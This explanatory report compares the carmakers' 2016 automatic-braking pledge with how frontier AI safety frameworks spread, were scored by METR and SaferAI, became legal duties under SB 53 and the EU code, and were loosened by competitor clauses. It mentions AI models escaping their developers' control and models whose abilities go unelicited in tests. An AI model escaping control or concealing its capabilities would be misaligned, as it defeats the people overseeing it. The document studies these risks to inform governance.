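Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had already reached the target by NHTSA's first progress report, so the pledge probably changed little for them. Toyota mattered more because it built about 2.5 million vehicles a year for the American market. It raised the share equipped with automatic emergency braking from 56% to 90% in a single year. By then about half of all new vehicles had the feature, up from less than a third a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Expensive brands tended to adopt it early, but Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover were among the last.

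Some companies changed quickly once they began. Ford went from 6% to 65% in a year, and Stellantis from 43% to 96%. A carmaker's decision to fit the system can cover hundreds of thousands of cars, and the system then brakes without any employee having to change a habit. Provided the system works well, adoption and use can therefore differ much less than they did with the surgical checklist.

Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are somewhat misleading. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), a separate count by Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, found automatic braking standard on all of the company's 2021 models. The company had not yet reported that these systems met the pledge's performance requirements, so its later jump to 60% may partly reflect testing and paperwork.

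The deadline seems to have influenced the slowest companies. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each rose by about 25 percentage points in the last year, and Kia, which had narrowly missed the target the year before, reached 100%. These companies may have been waiting for scheduled redesigns or cheaper sensors, but General Motors's record on heavier trucks suggests that the date itself mattered. By August 2023 it had fitted the system to 98% of its lighter vehicles and only 6% of its heavier ones, which had a later deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Heavier trucks may be harder to equip, although Mercedes-Benz went from fitting the system to none of its heavier trucks to fitting it to all of them in one year, well before the deadline.

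A shared deadline is a common cause, so the growing number of companies at the target doesn't show that they were copying one another.

### The effect on crashes

IIHS researchers found that warning and braking together cut rear-end crashes by about half, and that a warning alone cut them by more than a quarter. They compared police-reported crashes of cars that had the systems with those of the same models without them. This accounts for differences between models but not between drivers. When the feature was an optional extra, the people who paid for it may have been more careful than those who didn't, which would exaggerate the benefit.

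In 2016, IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. It later raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries. Both forecasts are projections based on the estimated effect per car, not observed reductions.

Any such forecast also depends on what carmakers would have done without the pledge. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the feature standard three years sooner than a regulation could, because it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule. But Tesla's and Mercedes-Benz's early figures suggest that some companies would have fitted the system without either. Nearly every carmaker signed, so there is no comparison group to show how many. I would guess that the pledge had little effect on the first few companies in the table and a considerable effect on the last few.

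### Whether the pledge delayed a stronger rule

One criticism of the pledge is that it set a low standard and took the pressure off NHTSA to write a better one. The agency presented the pledge as faster than regulation, and it did not propose a rule requiring the system on all new cars until May 2023, after Congress had ordered one in a 2021 infrastructure law. Critics also argue that without government regulation, nobody can guarantee the systems work well, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. Under the pledge, carmakers attested that their own systems met the requirements.

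The pledge's defenders replied from the start that it left companies free to build better systems, and many did. By late 2022, most carmakers' standard systems earned a higher rating than the pledge required, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS dropped the test from its award criteria because it no longer separated good systems from bad ones. However, research had shown that most pedestrian detection systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

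How much time the pledge saved depends on how quickly NHTSA would have acted without it. The rule that resulted from the 2021 law requires carmakers to comply almost eight years after the law passed. If NHTSA had begun a rule in March 2016 and taken equally long, the rule would have applied from about January 2024, only 16 months after the pledge's deadline. NHTSA might have taken longer. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, cites a congressional report on 22 safety rules that Congress ordered from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015. The agency had issued only six of them by 2022, all late.

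A rule written in 2016 would also have had to rely on the technology of the time, so it might not have been much stricter than the pledge. The pledge probably brought basic braking systems to many cars sooner. It may also have delayed better ones, though NHTSA could have avoided this by starting work on a stronger rule the day the carmakers signed.

### The federal rule and the dispute over it

NHTSA issued its rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the main requirements.

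| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline for large carmakers | September 2022 | September 2029 |

The difference is larger than it looks, because a car at 62 mph has about six times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 360 lives, prevent at least 24,000 injuries, and cost $354 million.

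The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency made small changes in November 2024, and the alliance went to court in January 2025. It argues that carmakers can't realistically meet the standard with available technology, and that cars built to meet it would brake unpredictably. Three days after the alliance went to court, the new Trump administration ordered a review of pending regulations, and the court put the case on hold in February at the government's request.

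On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to September 2031. The agency still has to consider public comments and issue a final decision, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is settled. At the end of 2026, the legal deadline was still September 2029 and the lawsuit was unresolved.

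NHTSA's main evidence for the delay is preliminary testing of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In a passage of its notice quoted by Land Line, the agency worries that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so could not legally sell them. Cathy Chase, who leads an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She said the original rule had already given the industry more than five years.

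The tests of 2025 models can support either side of the dispute. Engineers may not yet know how to build a reliable system at a reasonable price, or carmakers may have had too little reason to fit one before the law required it. The dispute does show that companies may promise to spread a feature that already works yet resist a rule requiring a better one. The pledge's standard was based on systems already on the road, and some companies were close to meeting it across all their models when they signed.

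### What made the pledge checkable

Anyone could tell whether a carmaker was on course to keep its promise. A new car either has automatic emergency braking or doesn't, so the company can calculate the share of its cars that have it. The pledge required the system to perform at a set level in tests that IIHS already used for its ratings, and it set a deadline for reaching the required share.

Because the carmakers' letters of commitment and annual reports were public, Consumer Reports could single out Fiat Chrysler in late 2020, when it was fitting the system to 14% of its vehicles, and demand to know how it would catch up. Consumer Reports also counted the models on which the system was standard, which could give a very different figure. Subaru had fitted the system to 99% of the vehicles it built, but it was standard on only 57% of its models, because three came with a manual gearbox unless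 the buyer paid extra.

Compliance also brought rewards. IIHS made automatic braking with pedestrian detection a condition of its safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars that had it as standard. Insurers hoped to learn enough about its effect on claims to offer discounts. A carmaker could earn a good rating even if its rivals were slow to adopt, so it had a reason to go ahead without them. How strong this incentive is depends on how often the raters raise their standards. NHTSA (2025) postponed an update to the braking criteria in its own ratings by one model year.

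The checks had gaps. The pledge had no interim targets, so Fiat Chrysler had not broken it in 2020. A company could stop reporting once it reached 95%, and IIHS then repeated the company's last figure, as it did for Tesla and BMW. Honda kept reporting after it reached 96% in 2021, and its figure fell to 93% the next year because of supply problems. If Honda had stopped reporting, the public might not have learned of the drop.

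Whether a carmaker met the target also depended on which vehicles were counted. In the 2016 announcement, carmakers promised to put the system on virtually all heavier trucks by September 2025. By 2023, IIHS described the target as 95% of all the vehicles a company made, including those trucks. General Motors already met that target, even though 94% of its heavier trucks lacked the system.

An AI developer could make a similar promise, such as to run a specified test on every new model before release and publish the score. The promise companies made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks is also easy to check, but counting the frameworks doesn't measure how well companies test their models. Independent testing is also harder for AI, because IIHS can buy a car and drive it at a target, while outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

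## The spread of frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks between September 2023 and March 2025. Carmakers took about seven years to fit automatic braking to nearly all their cars, but a framework is a document that a small team can write in a few months. Most companies published theirs around a deadline they had accepted at an international summit. They copied the general structure of the earliest frameworks, though several left out the parts that would most limit their managers.

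### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. If a model proves capable of something dangerous, the company must protect it in certain ways before going further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, is a fairly clear example. Going by the passages in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its rules on biological and chemical weapons work like this:

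1. OpenAI writes a threat model, a description of how an AI model might lead to severe harm. In this case, someone with basic technical training uses the model to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, called High. A model reaches High if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021.
3. Staff test whether the model has reached the threshold. They try to bring out everything it can do (elicitation), since a model may fail a test only because the testers used it badly.
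4. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as well as security controls while OpenAI is still developing it.
5. OpenAI does not release the model until those safeguards are in place. There is also a higher threshold, Critical, for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

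The fixed comparison with 2021 is sensible. If OpenAI compared each model with the best tools then available, a slightly better model would never seem to add much danger, however dangerous AI models in general had become.

Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are the weak points because someone has to interpret them. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group for this, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. Test results can also be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available by the time a longer laboratory study ends.

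### Twelve adopters in eighteen months

| Company | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | probably between May and December 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | probably between May and December 2024 |
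| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | probably February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | by March 2025 |

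The dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft come from METR's list, which Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces. The Cohere, Amazon and xAI documents appear to date from February 2025, based on their file names. METR names G42 in an entry dated 8 February 2025, though it may have edited the entry later.

The dates for Magic and Naver are inferences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025 to at least twelve, which implies no more than about five before then. METR's list puts Magic and Naver after Google DeepMind and before the February group. Nvidia is last on the list, and METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already covers all twelve companies.

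| | June 2023 | Dec 2023 | June 2024 | Dec 2024 | June 2025 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a framework at the end of the month | 0 | 2 | 3 to 5 | about 5 | 12 | 12 |

The number of companies with frameworks rose slowly, then quickly, then stopped rising, much like Rogers's S-shaped curve. Companies are often counted as frontier developers because they have a framework, so nearly all the developers in such a count will always have one. The count therefore doesn't show that every frontier developer adopted the practice.

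The signatories of the Seoul pledge are a better group for measuring adoption, because they joined before most of them had a framework. Twelve of the twenty (60%) had published one by December 2025. The other eight were IBM, Samsung and the six that METR listed as having published nothing. The Future of Life Institute reported that one of those six, Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, and it told another, Mistral, to publish a full one.

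### Why so many appeared in February 2025

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, and four more joined later. The next summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before it, and Microsoft published two days before.

Chance is a very poor explanation for the cluster of frameworks in February 2025. If the nine companies that followed Google DeepMind had each picked one of the ten months from June 2024 to March 2025 at random, the probability that at least five picked February would be less than one in a thousand.

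The simplest explanation for the timing of the February frameworks is the shared deadline, a common cause like the one that led so many of Ontario's hospitals to introduce checklists in the same month. The companies can't have been copying one another's published frameworks. Microsoft published its framework five days after Meta, and a large company needs longer than that to write such a policy and get its lawyers and executives to approve it. Their staff may, however, have discussed their drafts in private.

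The bunching of publication dates shows when the companies acted, but not whether they would ever have published without the pledge. Signing was easy for a company already planning a framework, so the signatories may have been the companies that were already willing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published. One would expect that whether the pledge made companies publish or merely attracted those that were going to publish anyway. Signing was neither necessary nor sufficient, since Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework without signing and eight signatories did not publish one.

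The deadline probably had some effect on the slower companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had well over a year to follow Anthropic's example, but none did so until days before the deadline.

### Anthropic, METR and the expected laws

Anthropic gives its own policy some of the credit for the spread of these frameworks. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the Seoul summit, so the summit may have influenced its timing as much as Anthropic did.

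Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, responded first, as would be expected if companies were imitating Anthropic. But they were also building the most capable models, which gave them more reason than most to plan for dangerous abilities. This makes it hard to tell whether they were imitating Anthropic, and the same problem made the tetracycline data hard to interpret.

METR has a competing, or at least overlapping, claim. It says that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and that the first company to pilot one did so that September. By then METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Published company policies* offers example drafts and invites AI companies to contact METR for support. METR therefore resembles the persistent advocate in the Bass model. Other nonprofits have played a similar part.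 For example, SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, helped write G42's framework.

METR and Anthropic can both be right. In the Bass model, the wait for a first adopter can be very long, but a developer adopted METR's idea within the year. To measure how much Anthropic's example added, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI's managers were planning before September 2023 and who was advising them.

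Companies may also have published frameworks because they expected a law to require it. A California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group to propose a different approach, and its final report came out in June 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In February 2025, companies could guess that California would act but not what it would demand. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, but experts were still drafting the code that would explain how to comply.

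The expectation of a law doesn't easily explain why so many companies published in the same few weeks. If that expectation had been the reason, more companies would probably have published as the laws became certain, but METR's count of companies with frameworks stayed at twelve from March to December 2025. Some of the companies without a framework may have expected to be exempt.

Influence between developers and lawmakers ran in both directions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest American state bills failed and that more modest ones, which "mirror industrial practice", became law. By publishing their frameworks early, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped determine what lawmakers regarded as normal.

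People can also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the same professionals move between companies, nonprofits and government. According to the contributor notes to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large team, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works for the California office that receives companies' safety reports. These moves make it likely that the people who write such policies know one another, which DiMaggio and Powell would have called normative pressure. But the moves came after the frameworks had spread, so they don't show that staff carried the idea from one company to the next.

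A combination of these causes fits the dates best. METR supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a leading company would accept it, and the Seoul deadline determined when most of the others published. The evidence for the deadline's effect is much stronger than the evidence for imitation, which depends mainly on two companies and on Anthropic's own account.

### What the later companies copied

Imitation is easier to see in the frameworks' text than in their dates, because several companies describe almost the same danger. Anthropic's weapons threshold covers help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's refers to an actor of medium skill with a scientific or technical education, G42's to an individual with only introductory biology experience, and Magic's to a malicious non-expert. The companies may have copied one another or consulted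 the same advisers, but they did not each work out the problem independently.

METR has counted how many frameworks contain each of nine elements.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards for released models | 11 | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
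| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | 7 |

The elements that nearly every company included are those that commit it to the least, such as a promise to update its policy. A promise to stop developing a model is a much larger commitment, and by METR's count four companies (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) had not made one. The signatories at Seoul had agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Cohere's framework has no condition for halting development or deployment.

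Weak elicitation may matter just as much. If testers don't bring out a model's full abilities, the model may never appear to cross a threshold, in which case none of the later commitments will apply.

METR's method limits what its count can show. METR took the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for them in the other companies' policies. The first three were therefore certain to score well, and the count would leave out anything new that a later company added. Cohere and Nvidia, for example, pay more attention to harms in particular uses, such as unlawful discrimination. Cohere also rejected some of the usual categories, arguing that research on whether AI models might replicate themselves lacks mature methods.

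The count also gives vague and precise commitments equal weight. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's final framework dropped specific thresholds that were in its draft.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each framework commits its company to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

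Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (the framework meets it as well as possible), with a few fixed steps in between. The wording "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas and gave each area a quarter of the total. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an overall score of 34%.

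The next table sets these scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each company had in December 2025.

| | METR's elements | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
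| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Six companies' frameworks include all nine elements, yet their scores range from 18% to 34%, so frameworks with the same elements can differ a great deal in the commitments they contain.

The first three companies to publish frameworks average 29% in SaferAI's scoring, and the other nine average 16%. This resembles quality programmes in American hospitals, where late adopters tended to copy the standard form. The gap is weak evidence that later AI companies did the same, because the early companies are also among the richest and had revised their frameworks by the time SaferAI scored them.

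Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it took the best existing answer to each criterion from any of the twelve. Every passage it needed would already be public. The gap is largest in governance, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven companies do not mention internal audits.

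The better passages in these frameworks haven't spread, which counts against the theory that companies in a small group quickly learn from one another. Lack of information can't be the reason, because every company can read its rivals' frameworks for free. But an internal auditor or a risk officer with real authority might delay a profitable release, so managers have a reason to leave both out even when they know that a competitor has one.

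A company's score doesn't prove that it is careful or careless. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with good internal practices and a short document would score badly. A framework can also earn marks for having thresholds even if they are set too high to catch anything. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since it draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop.

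The ranking depends on judgement as well. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can check them.

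### Whether companies do what they promised

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, based partly on the companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

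Public information about xAI makes its rating hard to accept. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share them. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft framework's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final version, published a month later, omitted those thresholds. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a release decision. Its reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework, barely above the D− they gave Z.ai, which has no framework.

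The frameworks have affected some decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. These were also the first three companies to publish frameworks.

Earlier voluntary pledges give some idea of what to expect. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, has a table showing how well sixteen companies kept one set of them, apparently the commitments made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards.

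| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Testing models by attacking them (red teaming) | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Letting outsiders report problems | 34% | 8 of 16 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 |

The figures are second-hand, so they should be treated with some caution. The low score for security may also partly reflect secrecy, because describing defences in public helps attackers. Still, the companies did best on publishing research and testing their own models, which many would have done without a pledge. The carmakers' promise to fit a braking system they already knew how to make was easy to keep for a similar reason.

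### From a voluntary document to a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, made publishing a framework mandatory for some developers when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and review it at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

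The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking a promise in it can now be illegal. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code is more specific than SB 53 about thresholds. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Some of the voluntary frameworks never described a risk level in advance.

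Anthropic announced its framework for the California law, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, covering both the California law and the European code. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks by the middle of 2026, though some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

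A company with two documents can promise more in the voluntary one and less in the one written for regulators. There may be good reasons for this, since legal requirements change and companies want to experiment. But because SB 53 holds a company to what it has written instead of setting standards itself, the company's lawyers have a reason to make the document for regulators vague.

The new duties seem to have changed what existing adopters publish more than they have led new companies to adopt frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework. Several companies with frameworks had by then weakened their promises to pause.

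SB 53 also does little to check whether a company follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and its attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi is more favourable and describes the law as "trust but verify", with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence, and government bodies checking their claims. The two views are compatible, because the state now receives information it can question but carries out no routine inspections. Ontario's health ministry was in much the same position when hospitals reported their own use of the checklist.

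California may go further. Newsom has signed two more laws, one on independent organisations that can assess AI models and one creating a register of AI auditors. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, in which companies largely write the rules they must follow.

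## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves, so any exceptions in those frameworks matter. By October 2025, at least six companies had indicated that they might consider rivals' models when deciding how strictly to protect their own. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first framework, dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised on the same day to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

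### Six competitor clauses

Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, compared the wording of these clauses. The earliest was a narrow exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

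Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It can lower its safeguards only if:

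- it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it announces the change publicly
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in 2025. In February, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but it may still lower its security for a model only slightly more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

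Three other companies included looser versions in their first frameworks, all published in February 2025. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without its model, so an equally dangerous rival model could put Meta's below it. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives more help than public research or "existing tools", which may include rivals' models.

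The clause making safety commitments depend on what rivals do spread among Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in about six months, compared with eight months for their first frameworks. The companies may have copied one another, but they also faced the same competition, which gave each a reason to want an exception.

### Whether a rival's weak safeguards justify weaker ones

Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk if someone else already had an equally dangerous model without protection. OpenAI argues that a rival without safeguards limits how much its own can achieve. The other four companies don't explain their approach in detail. Williams and colleagues suggest a further motive that appears in none of the frameworks, that safeguards take time and money and may put a company at a disadvantage.

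The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose two models could give equally good help with a biological weapon, and only one refuses. A terrorist who knows both and can easily switch will use the other, so the refusal prevents nothing. But the terrorist may know only the more famous model, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight one. If the two models are good at different things, the terrorist may also do better with both than with either alone.

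The argument is much weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever another company's chatbot does, so the harm grows with the number of users. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with each poorly controlled model. If each has a 1% chance of escaping from its developer, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and almost 6% with six, assuming the chances are independent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

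A company may not be able to tell when a competitor clause allows it to relax its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without knowing for certain whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. To use a competitor clause, a company must make the same judgement about a rival's model with less information. It must also assess the rival's safeguards, some of which may be secret. Mistakes are likely to favour relaxing, because a company saves money if it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards. Companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which would reduce the guesswork, but their frameworks don't explain how to compare models and safeguards.

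A single careless developer could allow several others to relax their safeguards. In Granovetter's terms, a company with a clause like Anthropic's has a threshold of one. It can relax its safeguards when one rival has weaker ones, even if ten others keep theirs. A clause that applied only when most leading developers had weaker safeguards would be much harder to trigger.

OpenAI's conditions partly address this objection. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the careless developer's, but if that developer has none, almost any safeguard would meet this condition. Its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk is a stronger limit, though OpenAI itself decides what is meaningful.

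Small increases can also add up. Suppose six companies each relax a safeguard, and each raises the total risk by 2%, an amount it considers minor. Together they raise it by about 13%. If every company then treats the new level as normal and repeats this four more times, the total risk ends up about 81% higher than at the start.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison with AI is fair for accidents, since an airline's precautions mainly protect its own passengers. It works less well for weapons built with AI's help, because the victims need not be users of any model and a terrorist can choose any available model.

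The case for relaxing safeguards because of a rival's model is strongest when that model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The European Union's Code of Practice seems to allow companies to consider open-weight models when they decide how well to protect their own models against theft. A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally good one is free. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best proprietary models by only a few months, so a company that applied this reasoning consistently would still need to protect its newest models, but could relax its protections for any given level of ability fairly soon after reaching it.

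A company that used its clause to relax its safeguards might also face lawsuits. Introducing the safeguards would have shown that it knew about the danger, so it could not easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at several asbestos mines. Some courts would hold each mine responsible, even though avoiding any single mine would not have prevented the illness.

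### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic went beyond a competitor clause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

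The old clause allowed an exception to a general rule, but the new condition, which requires a company to pause only if it has a significant lead, could remove the obligation to pause in most realistic circumstances. At most one company can have such a lead at any time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had this condition, none of them would have to pause while their best models' scores were as close as they were on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, however dangerous those models were.

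Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with two lists. The first contains safeguards it plans to put in place whatever its rivals do. The second contains stricter safeguards that it thinks would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. It describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and has promised to grade its own progress.

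Anthropic is also to publish a risk report every three to six months that explains how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a copy of the report with little or nothing removed. Anthropic did not think its models in February 2026 required such a review yet, but it was already running trials of the process.

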